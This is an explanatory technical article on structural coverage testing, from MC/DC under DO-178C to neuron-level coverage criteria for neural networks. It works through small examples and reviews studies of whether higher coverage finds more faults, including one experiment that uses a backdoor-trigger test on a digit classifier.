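# Structural coverage testing of neural networks and what to do about surprising results

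## What does structural coverage tell a software tester, and what changes with a neural network?

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure a set of tests has exercised, usually as a percentage. Engineers who build safety-critical software, especially for aircraft, use it to check their testing. If no test ran some part of the program, someone has to explain why. Since about 2017, researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to data. The measure typically counts the network's small computing units that became active during testing. Whether this count helps a tester, and how to respond to a surprising result, depends on what made coverage useful for ordinary software.

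### Three measures on a three-line program

Take a made-up cockpit alarm that should sound when the aircraft is too low or is descending too fast:

```
warn = false
if low or fast:
    warn = true
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. A single test with "low" true and "fast" false runs all three lines and scores 100%. That test would also pass on a faulty program that always sounded the alarm. In their NASA tutorial, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) repeat an older verdict that the measure is so weak that it is "generally considered useless", and they treat it as a bare minimum.

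Branch coverage is stricter, requiring tests that take both the true and the false branch of every "if", according to *SWE-189*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook. Aviation documents use a similar measure, decision coverage. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) gives the official definition, which requires that every decision (the whole true-or-false expression) come out both ways and that the tests use every entry and exit point of the program. For the alarm, both measures require the same second test, in which both conditions are false. But neither test sets "fast" to true, so a program that mistakenly left out that condition and checked only "if low" would pass both.

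Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this hole. It asks for tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself.

| Test | low | fast | warn | Measure at 100% once this test is added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | true | false | true | statement |
| 2 | false | false | false | branch and decision |
| 3 | false | true | true | MC/DC |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "low" and tests 2 and 3 only in "fast", and in both pairs the outcome changes.

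A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report a survey of software from five airborne units that found two expressions with 36 conditions or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or some 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

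Chen (2023), in *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C*, ran 1,000 random tests on TCAS, a small collision-avoidance program. After 100 tests, statement coverage was 91%, decision coverage was 63% and MC/DC was 43%. After all 1,000, they were 99%, 94% and 84%. No set of tests could have brought statement coverage to 100%, because TCAS contains code that no input can reach, so a gap in coverage does not always mean that the tester did too little testing.

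### Why the tests must come from the requirements

Makers of airborne software use the DO-178C standard to show aviation authorities that their software is fit to fly. The standard grades software by how much safety depends on it. According to Chen, level A, the most critical, requires statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC; level B requires statement and decision coverage, and level C requires only statement coverage.

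Under the standard, however, testers write tests to check the requirements, not to achieve coverage. The requirements state what the software must or must not do, and testers derive both the inputs and the expected results from them. They run the tests, check that every requirement has tests, and only then look at which code ran. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, points out that the 2011 edition made it explicit that only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage.

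Suppose the alarm's programmer did write "if low" and forgot about fast descents. A tester who works from the code sees one condition, writes one test for each of its two values, and achieves full coverage on all three measures. Both tests pass, but the alarm stays silent in a fast descent. Code-based tests cannot find a requirement that nobody implemented, as Hayhurst and colleagues explain, and a tester reading the code also tends to assume its output is correct. A tester working from the requirement would have tried a fast descent and seen the failure.

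Coverage helps with the opposite mistake, code that does something nobody asked for. Suppose the program has a fourth line:

```
if test_mode: warn = false
```

The requirements don't mention a test mode, so no requirements-based test switches it on, and every test passes even though the program contains a way to silence the alarm. A coverage report exposes the problem by showing that the command after the colon never ran. This is the main argument for measuring structural coverage. If the tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage shows that the tests exercised all the code, there is much less room for unintended functions.

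### Four causes of a gap

NASA's handbook entry lists the same four explanations for code that did not run as Hayhurst and colleagues do. DO-178C broadens one of them, dead code, to extraneous code. Any of the four could explain why the line that silences the alarm did not run.

| Cause | What it would mean for the alarm | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate tests | A requirement does provide for a test mode, but nobody tested it | Add a test based on that requirement |
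| Inadequate requirements | Ground crews need the test mode, but nobody wrote that down | Write the requirement, then test against it |
| Extraneous code, including dead code | A programmer left the line in after debugging | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | The line serves another version of the aircraft, which has a test switch | Keep it, and make sure that it cannot run on this one |

Advice on the last two rows varies a little. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says that extraneous code should be removed. NASA accepts that a project may leave it in untested, but wants the manager to make sure that it does not run by accident. Pothon explains that deactivated code, which is there on purpose, must trace to a requirement under DO-178C like any other code, and that the designers must build in a mechanism to prevent its activation.

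A coverage gap can also lead a tester to a coding error, even when every test has passed. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer has typed "B and (B xor C)". Four tests that would give full MC/DC on the correct code also produce the right answers on the faulty code, but they don't fully cover its "xor". To write the missing test, an engineer goes back to the requirement, finds an A where the code has a B, and corrects the code. The coverage percentage only prompts the engineer to compare the requirement with the code, and the engineer can find the fault because both are readable.

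Full coverage, on the other hand, proves rather little. Code that ran once, with one set of values, may still fail with another.

### Neurons in place of statements

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each layer uses the numbers from the layer before to compute new ones. Each neuron computes a single number. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −3 and a constant of 1. If it receives 2 and 1, the sum is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, and the neuron outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 2, the sum is 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, and the neuron outputs 0.

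The output is called the neuron's activation. Testers call a neuron active when its activation is above a threshold, often zero, so this neuron is active for the first pair of numbers and inactive for the second.

A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It adjusts them bit by bit so that the network's outputs come closer to the correct ones on the training data, such as thousands of labelled photographs. Developers then run the network on test data, which they have kept out of training, to see how well it works on new inputs.

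Measuring ordinary code coverage on a neural network is easy and nearly pointless. The program that runs the network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and apply ReLU, and one photograph is usually enough to execute all of it. That photograph also covers both branches of the ReLU instruction, because it produces thousands of sums, some positive and some negative. After one test, the tester has 100% coverage but knows nothing about the weights, which determine how the network behaves. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore argue that the traditional measures do not carry over directly, and they propose new ones modelled on MC/DC.

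Testers can get around this problem by treating each neuron as if it were a piece of code. The simplest such measure is neuron coverage, the proportion of neurons that the tests activated. In *From Neuron Coverage*, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) liken it to statement or branch coverage and describe its value for judging a test suite as a hypothesis. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues likewise observe, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, that its users implicitly assume higher coverage means better tests. A ReLU is a small "if", which makes the comparison with code appealing, but the comparison also assumes that an inactive neuron means something like what an unexecuted line does.

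### Ashmore and Banks's objection

In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, a presentation on research for the UK Ministry of Defence, Ashmore and Banks (2021) name four properties that make coverage work for ordinary software, and argue that neural networks have none of them. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Ashmore co-authored the MC/DC-like criteria of Sun and colleagues.

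Neural networks lack a complete set of requirements because developers use them for what Ashmore and Banks call "open" problems, where no set of requirements is at once accurate, complete, unambiguous and verifiable. For example, it is easy to ask for a system that recognises pedestrians but hard to specify which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. A developer who could specify this would have little need for a network.

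Another is that engineers can break the requirements down. In aviation software, they split each high-level requirement into lower-level ones until each is small enough to code and test, so that the results for the pieces together give confidence in the whole. Ashmore and Banks accept that some of this may be possible for a network, but not to a level that anyone could code against directly, and the requirements stop well short of describing individual neurons.

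In ordinary software, structure and behaviour are closely linked. For example, an engineer can read a line of code that silences an alarm and see what it does. In a neural network, the link between a neuron's activation and the whole network's behaviour is, in Ashmore and Banks's words, "indirect and not well-understood".

Lastly, coverage is easy to measure in ordinary code, but it can be harder to measure in a neural network because highly optimised hardware may not give a tester ready access to each neuron's activation. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl add in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that developers retrain their networks repeatedly, and a measure that depends on the network's structure must be recalculated each time.

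The difficulty of measuring coverage seems the least important of these four differences, since a developer can usually run the network on a machine that records activations. The developer would then have to show that the network behaves the same on the hardware in the aircraft or car, but testers of ordinary code have a similar duty when they insert probes into a program to measure its coverage.

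Ordinary programs can have incomplete requirements too. Hayhurst and colleagues say that requirements may leave out some of what a program does, and they give this as a reason for measuring structural coverage. But ordinary code is legible, so a tester who finds a line without a requirement can work out what the line is for, then write the requirement or delete the line. A tester can also read a neuron's weights, but they do not show what the neuron is for, and its purpose may have no short description. The weak link between structure and behaviour therefore seems the most damaging of the four objections, because each of the standard's remedies starts with someone understanding the part that did not run.

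Ashmore and Banks think that existing techniques can partly meet both aims of requirements-based testing with coverage. The first aim is to show that the software satisfies its requirements. For this they point to work on robustness against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer), more disciplined ways of specifying requirements, mathematical methods that follow a whole range of inputs through the network at once, and training that builds in logical constraints. The second aim is to show that the requirements account for everything the software does. For this they suggest tests that deliberately span the possible inputs, normal operation, failures and attacks. They also suggest methods that infer a network's properties automatically and methods that detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. A backdoor is perhaps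 the closest counterpart to the line that silences the alarm, and looking for one requires a dedicated method.

They also see five other uses for network coverage:

- deciding whether it is worth collecting more training data
- comparing the training data with independent verification data as the network processes them
- generating new inputs that would usefully extend the training data
- choosing between networks that perform about equally well, by taking the one with the better coverage
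- monitoring a network in operation, by comparing its activation patterns (the record of which neurons are active for an input) with a benchmark

The slides propose these five possible uses of coverage but report no experiments on them. Low coverage also has different implications here than in DO-178C, where a gap starts an inquiry into tests, requirements and code. Three of the five proposals concern the choice of data, and in the comparison between networks, poor coverage counts against the network itself.

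Suppose a network answers every test correctly, but one of its neurons stays at zero in all of them. The tests may lack an input that would activate it, or the developers may have overlooked a kind of situation that their requirements should mention. The neuron may also be unnecessary, or it may respond only to conditions in which nobody intends to use the system, which would make it something like deactivated code. When a line of code is never executed, an engineer decides between such explanations by reading the line and tracing it to a requirement. Neither is possible with a neuron, so the engineer needs another way to tell which of these four causes, if any, applies.

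## How is the coverage of a neural network measured?

To measure a network's coverage, a tester has to decide which parts of the network to list and what a test must do to cover one. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen coverage measures since 2017. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the unit they count, which may be a single neuron, a group of neurons in one layer, or neurons in different layers. For nearly all of these measures, the tester divides the network into units, applies a rule that scores each unit based on the tests, and adds up the scores, usually dividing by the number of units to get a percentage.

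### A network with four hidden neurons

A made-up network is small enough to score by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. Four neurons form its hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output), and the output y combines them:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
h4 = ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 0.5)
y  = h1 − h2 + 2·h3 + h4
```

The network's answer is "positive" when y exceeds 0. The test suite has three inputs.

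| Test | (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| B | (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | not positive |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not positive |

The neurons h3 and h4 output zero in all three tests. A coverage criterion counts them as uncovered but cannot show why they output zero.

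### Counting single neurons

Neuron coverage, the oldest of these measures, comes from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, which is also the name of their testing tool. With t as the activation threshold, its formula is:

```
neuron coverage = (neurons with output > t in at least one test) / (all neurons)
```

The paper's printed formula uses "for all" tests, but the definition in words only makes sense with "at least one". With t = 0, test A activates h1 and test B activates h2, so the suite scores 2 of 4, or 50%. Test C does not raise the score. Counting y as a neuron would give 3 of 5, but the scores below leave y out.

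Pei and colleagues offer some evidence that the count of activated neurons tracks differences between inputs. They compared pairs of images in LeNet-5, a network of 268 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons, while two images of different digits shared only 46. They also ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks. These inputs achieved full code coverage in every network but never activated more than about a third of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

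Neuron coverage treats an output of 0.01 and an output of 50 alike. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, wanted something finer. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, which gives the neuron a training range. They then cut this range into k equal sections and count how many of the sections the tests hit:

```
k-multisection coverage = (sections hit, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)
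```

Suppose h1 has a training range of [0, 0.8] and outputs 0.5, 0 and 0 in the three tests. With k = 2, the sections run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.8. The outputs hit both, so h1 scores 2 of 2. With k = 4, each section is 0.2 wide, and the same outputs hit only the lowest section and the one from 0.4 to 0.6, so h1 scores 2 of 4. Its coverage has halved although the tests and the network are the same. Each test produces one output per neuron, so three tests can hit at most three of a neuron's sections. With k = 1,000, they could not score above 0.3%.

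What lies outside the training range also interests Ma and colleagues, who call it the corner-case region and expect faults there as well as inside. Each neuron has one such region above its range and one below. Neuron boundary coverage counts both, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper one:

```
neuron boundary coverage = (upper regions hit + lower regions hit) / (2 × number of neurons)
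strong neuron activation coverage = (upper regions hit) / (number of neurons)
```

The input (1, 0) makes h1 output 1, which is above 0.8 and so falls in its upper region. To score the whole network, suppose that h2 has the same training range as h1 and that every neuron output 0 for some training input. Tests A, B and C then score zero on both measures. Adding (1, 0) raises boundary coverage to 1 of 8 and strong activation coverage to 1 of 4. No input can reach the lower regions, which lie below zero, because a ReLU never outputs less than zero, so boundary coverage of this network cannot exceed 50%.

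If a neuron's output for a test input falls outside the range seen in training, the input differs from the training data in at least that neuron. Surprise adequacy extends this idea by measuring how far all the activations for an input lie from those seen in training.

### Counting neurons within a layer

A neuron's output may matter less than how it compares with its neighbours' outputs. For top-k neuron coverage, Ma and colleagues pick out the k neurons with the largest outputs in each layer, test by test:

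```
top-k neuron coverage = (neurons in their layer's top k in at least one test) / (all neurons)
```

With k = 1, h1 has the highest activation in test A and h2 has the highest in test B. In test C all four neurons tie at zero, and the definition has no rule for ties. A program that picks the first tied neuron on its list picks h1, and the suite scores 2 of 4. A program that picks the last one counts h4 as covered, although h4 was never active, and the suite scores 3 of 4. Large networks seldom produce a layer full of zeros, but the same problem occurs in any layer with fewer than k active neurons.

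A companion measure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of top neurons that the tests produce across all the layers. The result is a count rather than a percentage. Ma and colleagues ran 10,000 digit images through LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, and found 76 patterns for k = 1 and 3,716 for k = 3. On two large photograph classifiers, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns even for k = 1, so almost every image had its own pattern and the measure was little more than a count of the images.

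Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to all of this sorting into states. Neurons output continuous values, they argue, and the neurons in a layer work together, so it is misleading to score them one at a time as on or off. Their own measure, NeuraL Coverage or NLC, takes the layer as its unit and measures how widely the layer's outputs spread over the test suite. It rests on covariance, which is positive when two neurons' outputs tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls:

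```
cov(i, j) = average over the tests of (output of i − mean of i) × (output of j − mean of j)
NLC of a layer = (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j) / m²
```

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer. The sum includes each neuron paired with itself, in which case the covariance is the variance of its outputs. The NLC of a network is the sum over its layers.

On tests A and B alone, h1 outputs 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625. The variance of h2 is the same, and the covariance of the two is −0.0625 because one is high when the other is low. Neurons h3 and h4 output 0 on both tests, so they contribute nothing. The sum of absolute values has four terms of 0.0625 (the covariance is counted once in each order) and comes to 0.25, so the hidden layer's NLC is 0.25 / 16 = 0.0156.

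Adding test C, where every hidden output is zero, lowers the two variances to 0.0556 and shrinks the covariance to −0.0278. The sum is now 0.1667 and the NLC is 0.0104, a third lower than without the test.

Yuan and colleagues handle such falls by updating the score only when it rises. If the tests run in the order A, B, C, the program ignores C and the result is 0.0156. In the order C, A, B, the score rises from 0 to 0.0039 and then to 0.0104, so the program keeps all three tests but ends with a lower score. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) question whether NLC is a coverage criterion at all, both on these grounds and because it has no upper limit.

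### Counting connections between layers

Sign-sign coverage adapts the paired tests of MC/DC. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover the pair (a, b), where b lies in the layer after a, if three things hold:

- a switches between active and inactive from one test to the other
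- every other neuron in a's layer stays as it was, active or inactive
- b switches too

The score is the share of such pairs that the suite covers. In the example, a neuron counts as active when its value exceeds 0, including y, which has no ReLU. Between tests A and C, h1 switches off, the other three hidden neurons stay inactive, and y goes from 0.5 to 0, which changes the answer. The two tests therefore cover (h1, y). Tests A and B cover nothing, because h1 and h2 both switch. Between tests B and C, only h2 switches, but y goes from −0.5 to 0, so the answer stays "not positive" and the pair (h2, y) is not covered. The suite covers one of the four pairs that lead from the hidden layer to y.

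Which tests cover a pair of neurons can depend on whether a weighted sum of exactly zero counts as active. In the formula of Sun and colleagues, a neuron is active when its weighted sum is zero or more. Under that rule, h1 and h2 are both active in test C, so h2 rather than h1 switches between A and C, and those tests no longer cover (h1, y). If the same rule applies to y, tests B and C cover the pair instead, because h1's sum goes from −0.5 to 0, h2 stays active, and y rises from −0.5 to 0. But h1 outputs zero in both tests. The change in y comes entirely from h2, whose output falls from 0.5 to 0 even though it counts as active in both tests.

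Exact zeros are rare in practice, but the weakness shown by the example doesn't depend on them. MC/DC normally holds the other conditions fixed. Sign-sign coverage requires the other neurons to keep their states but lets their values change, so a large change in one of them may have flipped the decision.

Sun and colleagues add three variants in which a large change in value replaces one or both of the switches. In value-sign coverage, for example, the earlier layer's values change by a large amount without any of its neurons switching, and the decision neuron switches. The tester has to define what counts as large. In their experiments, a decision neuron's value had to grow at least twofold for one variant and fivefold for another, and they describe these choices as experimental.

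Few test suites would contain the right pairs of inputs by chance, so Sun and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for them. The pairs it found achieved sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100% on ten digit-recognising networks with between 152 and 378 hidden neurons.

Causality-aware coverage also looks at connections but uses statistics over the whole suite. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the measure represents the network as a graph with an edge from each neuron to every neuron it feeds, and the score is the share of edges that an analyst could recover from the activations alone:

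```
causality-aware coverage = (edges recovered from the activations) / (edges in the network)
```

To check an edge from a to b, it isn't enough to see whether their outputs are related. Other neurons that feed b may happen to vary along with a, and the relation may come from them. The method therefore turns these neurons down. It calculates a share α for each one and multiplies its output by 1 − α:

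```
α for neuron v = |cov(v, a)| / (sum of |cov(u, a)| over all the other neurons u that feed b)
```

It then recalculates b with the reduced outputs and tests whether a and the new b are statistically independent. If the test indicates dependence, the edge counts as recovered.

For the edge from h1 to y, only h2 varies along with h1 over tests A, B and C, so its share is 1 and its reduced output is 0. The recalculated y is 0.5, 0 and 0, identical to h1. For the edge from h2 to y, the same steps give −h2. Three tests are far too few for a real independence test, but a larger suite of the same kind would recover both edges. No suite could recover the edges from h3 and h4 while these stay at zero, since a constant has no statistical relation to anything. This kind of suite could therefore score at most 2 of 4. It gets credit for h2, which it did not get under sign-sign coverage, because the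 dependence can be detected without y crossing zero.

### Which criteria imply others

In ordinary software, full MC/DC implies full decision coverage. Sun and colleagues define a similar ordering for networks, in which one criterion is weaker than another if every test suite that reaches 100% on the stronger also reaches 100% on the weaker.

Neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage because a suite that covers every pair also activates every neuron. Covering a pair requires both of its neurons to switch between two tests, so each must be active in one of them. But a suite can activate every neuron without covering every pair. The example suggests why, since test B activates h2 but the suite has no two tests between which h2 alone switches the answer.

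Several other relations follow from the definitions, at least for ReLU neurons and a threshold of zero:

- Full boundary coverage implies full strong activation coverage, because it includes all the upper regions. That in turn implies full neuron coverage, because an output above the training maximum must be above zero.
- Full multisection coverage implies full neuron coverage if k is at least 2 and every neuron was active for some training input, since the top section of each range then lies above zero. Full coverage for k = 4 also implies full coverage for k = 2, whose sections are the same ones joined in pairs.
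- Multisection and boundary coverage don't imply each other. They score opposite sides of the same limits.
- Top-k coverage and neuron coverage don't imply each other either. A neuron can be active in every test and never rank first, and a tie at zero can put an inactive neuron on top.

NLC has no 100% level, so it can't be placed in the ordering. Sun and colleagues argue that the criteria of Ma and colleagues are special cases of their own, given a suitable definition of a large change. They rank safety coverage above all of these criteria. Safety coverage is an earlier proposal that requires a test for every activation pattern the network can produce, much as path coverage requires a test for every path through a program. Tests A, B and C produce three patterns (only h1 active, only h2 active, and neither active) out of 16 conceivable ones. With 268 neurons, the number of conceivable patterns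 has 81 digits.

The ordering applies only to complete coverage, but testers get partial scores in practice. If even one neuron can never become active, no test suite can reach 100% on neuron coverage or sign-sign coverage.

### What the criteria cost to compute

Every criterion requires running the network once per test. The table shows the additional computation each criterion needs, mostly based on Ren and colleagues' calculations, alongside the scores from the example. S is the number of tests, m is the number of neurons in the network, and n is the number of neurons in one layer.

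| Criterion | Score for A, B and C | Further work grows with | Memory grows with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 4 | S × m | m |
| k-multisection | h1 only: 2 of 2 (k = 2), 2 of 4 (k = 4) | S × k × m, plus a run over the training data | k × m |
| Boundary | 0 of 8 | S × m, plus a run over the training data | m |
| Strong activation | 0 of 4 | S × m, plus a run over the training data | m |
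| Top-k neurons (k = 1) | 2 or 3 of 4, depending on the tie | S × n log n, added up over the layers | m |
| NLC | 0.0104 or 0.0156, depending on the order | S × n², added up over the layers | n², added up over the layers |
| Sign-sign | 1 of 4 | S² × m² | number of connections |
| Causality-aware | at most 2 of 4 | S × n² for the chosen layers, plus a test for each connection | n² for the chosen layers |

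The single-neuron criteria take little compute. The factor k for multisection coverage looks avoidable, because a program can find the right section with one division instead of checking all k.

NLC needs more memory and computation than neuron coverage because it keeps a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, that means a table of a million numbers, where neuron coverage needs 1,000 yes-or-no entries. Yuan and colleagues say the computation needed to add a test grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while Ren and colleagues say it grows with the square of that number. The square seems right, because although the update formula saves work by not going back over earlier tests, it changes the whole table each time. For causality-aware coverage, Ren and colleagues limit the computation by analysing three layers, which earlier work had found to be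 enough.

Sign-sign coverage compares tests in pairs, and 10,000 tests make about 50 million pairs. Yuan and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they considered it infeasible for modern networks, and Ren and colleagues also set it aside. The count grows even faster for criteria that list combinations of neuron states. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains 166 million groups of three, each with eight possible states.

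The speed of measuring coverage depends on how the code is written as well as on how much arithmetic is needed. Yuan and colleagues examined the published code for the older criteria and found that testing tools spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage, mostly in slow loops. They rewrote the calculations as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle well, and made them more than 100 times faster.

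### How thresholds and ranges change the score

Unlike statement coverage, neuron coverage depends on a threshold that the tester chooses. A neuron counts as active only if its output is above the threshold. In the example, coverage is 2 of 4 neurons at a threshold of 0.25. At 0.5 it is 0 of 4, because the largest output is exactly 0.5.

Changing the threshold can reverse a comparison between two test suites. Yuan and colleagues took a network that classifies film reviews and measured how much neuron coverage each suite added to that of the training data. One suite consisted of genuine test reviews. They made the other, which was the same size, by shuffling the words of just 100 texts. The shuffled suite added more coverage at a threshold of 0.25 (0.018% against 0.012%), but the genuine reviews added more at 0.75 (2.19% against 1.00%).

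The criteria in *DeepGauge* also have settings. Ma and colleagues varied these settings while running the same 10,000 digit images through LeNet-4, a network with 148 neurons.

| Criterion | Setting | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-multisection | k = 1,000 | 70.4% |
| | k = 10,000 | 39.7% |
| Boundary | training range as recorded | 9.1% |
| | range widened by half a standard deviation at each end | 0.7% |
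| | range widened by one standard deviation at each end | 0.3% |
| Top-k neurons | k = 1 | 62.2% |
| | k = 2 | 79.1% |
| | k = 3 | 85.1% |

Boundary coverage fell by more than 90% when the range was widened by half a standard deviation, so most of the outputs that had counted as corner cases were just outside the original range. The recorded range is also sensitive to individual training inputs, because a single extreme input sets each end. If the training data for the example had included (1, 0), the training range of h1 would reach 1 and the same input would no longer count as a corner case.

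The number of tests also limits some scores. Ma and colleagues report multisection coverage of 13.5% and 22.8% for their two large photo classifiers, with k = 10,000 sections per neuron. They used 5,000 images, and each image can hit at most one section per neuron, so no set of 5,000 images could have scored above 50%.

### Scaling and pooling

Neurons in different layers can have outputs of very different sizes, and a threshold that suits one layer may be useless in another. Pei and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs of some networks, one layer and one test at a time, so that the lowest output in the layer becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

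```
scaled output = (output − lowest in layer) / (highest in layer − lowest in layer)
```

Scaling changes the hidden outputs in test A from 0.5, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 0, 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the suite covers 2 of 4 neurons with scaling and none without it. For test C the formula divides zero by zero, so a program needs a special rule for that case. The drawback of scaling is that the largest output in a layer otherwise always becomes 1. For the input (0.51, 0.50), h1 outputs only 0.01 but still passes any threshold below 1. Scaled neuron coverage therefore behaves partly like top-k coverage, since the neuron with the largest output in each layer counts as covered however small that output is.

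Without scaling, two networks that give the same answer to every input can get different coverage scores on the same tests. If we replace h1 with ReLU(2·x1 − 2·x2), which doubles its output, and halve its weight in y, the network's answers stay the same. But in test A the output of h1 is now 1, so at a threshold of 0.75 neuron coverage rises from 0 of 4 to 1 of 4. If we double the outputs of all four hidden neurons in this way, the hidden layer's NLC becomes four times as large. Multisection and boundary coverage don't change, because the training range doubles along with the outputs. Sign-sign coverage doesn't change either, because it depends only on whether a value is above zero.

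The coverage of an image network also depends on what counts as a neuron. Many layers in these networks consist of filters, each of which applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a grid of outputs. A tester can count each position as a neuron or pool the grid into one number per filter. Suppose a filter's grid has three positions, with outputs of 0.5, 0 and 0, and the activation threshold is 0.25. Counting each position as a neuron gives a coverage of 1 out of 3. Pooling by the maximum gives 0.5, which is above the threshold, so coverage is 1 out of 1. Pooling by the average gives 0.17, so coverage is 0 out of 1.

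A percentage of neurons covered means little unless the tester says which neurons were counted, because counting conventions differ widely. For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, Pei and colleagues count 14,888 neurons and Yuan and colleagues 13,416. Both figures are far too small to count every position in a channel as a separate neuron. The difference, 1,472, is the number of channels in the network's five pooling layers, which merge neighbouring outputs, so Pei and colleagues probably counted those layers and Yuan and colleagues did not. For ResNet-50, another standard classifier, the two counts are 94,059 and 27,560. When Pei and colleagues timed how quickly their tool reached 100% coverage, they also left out the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before, because some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate.

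## Do test suites with higher coverage find more faults?

Coverage is a good way to judge a test suite only if suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults. To check this, researchers build suites that differ in known ways, measure the coverage of each, and compare it with the faults each suite finds. A fault in ordinary software is a mistake in the code, but in most studies of neural networks, researchers instead count the inputs that the network gets wrong. They make many of these inputs themselves by altering ordinary ones.

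Suite size complicates the comparison. A larger suite usually has higher coverage and also tends to expose more wrong answers, so the two can rise together even if coverage adds no information beyond the number of tests. This problem also affects ordinary programs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness after controlling for suite size.

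### Coverage or adversarial search?

Early support for the network criteria came largely from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues, for instance, added adversarial examples to a set of ordinary test images and found that coverage rose. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that such results may have little to do with coverage.

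Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide the outputs of a network's neurons into a very large number of small regions. In a preliminary exploration, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples spread throughout this space, while the available natural samples were very sparse. If almost every region contains some input that the network gets wrong, a program that searches for wrong answers will find them wherever it searches. Its inputs will also cover new regions, so coverage and the number of faults found will rise together. Li and colleagues think the fault detection in earlier reports was probably due to the adversarial search rather than the high coverage.

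Suite size can also easily mislead, as a small experiment by Yan and colleagues shows. They started with 5,000 images of handwritten digits, which gave the LeNet-5 network a multisection coverage of 61.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 65.9%, while adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 68.8%. The network classifies 98.7% of ordinary images correctly, so only about 64 of the added ordinary images would have been misclassified. The increase from adversarial examples is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the criterion detects faults.

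### Digits, perturbed images and a backdoor

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) kept the size of their test suites fixed. Their tool, DNNCov, calculates 14 coverage scores for each suite: neuron coverage at four thresholds, multisection and top-k coverage at two settings each, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, and sign-sign coverage with its three variants. They used it in three experiments, each with a different digit-recognising network.

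In the first experiment, which was about variety rather than faults, Usman and colleagues built suites of 800 images containing between one and ten different digits. In the other two, they started with 1,000 ordinary images and replaced up to 10% of them with images the network tends to get wrong. Some of these were adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The others carried a backdoor trigger, a small white square in the corner. Usman and colleagues had put this square on 600 of the 60,000 training images, and the resulting network classified images with the square as a 7.

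| Change to the suite | Accuracy | Scores that rose, out of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From one digit to ten | 97.0% to 96.6% | 11 |
| From no adversarial images to 10% | 98.2% to 88.5% | 10 |
| From no images with the trigger to 10% | 98.5% to 89.6% | 5 |

Variety raised most of the coverage scores even though accuracy hardly changed, so coverage reflected a difference between the suites that accuracy did not. The exceptions were neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, which was already 100% with a single digit, and sign-sign coverage and one of its variants, which were 0% in every suite.

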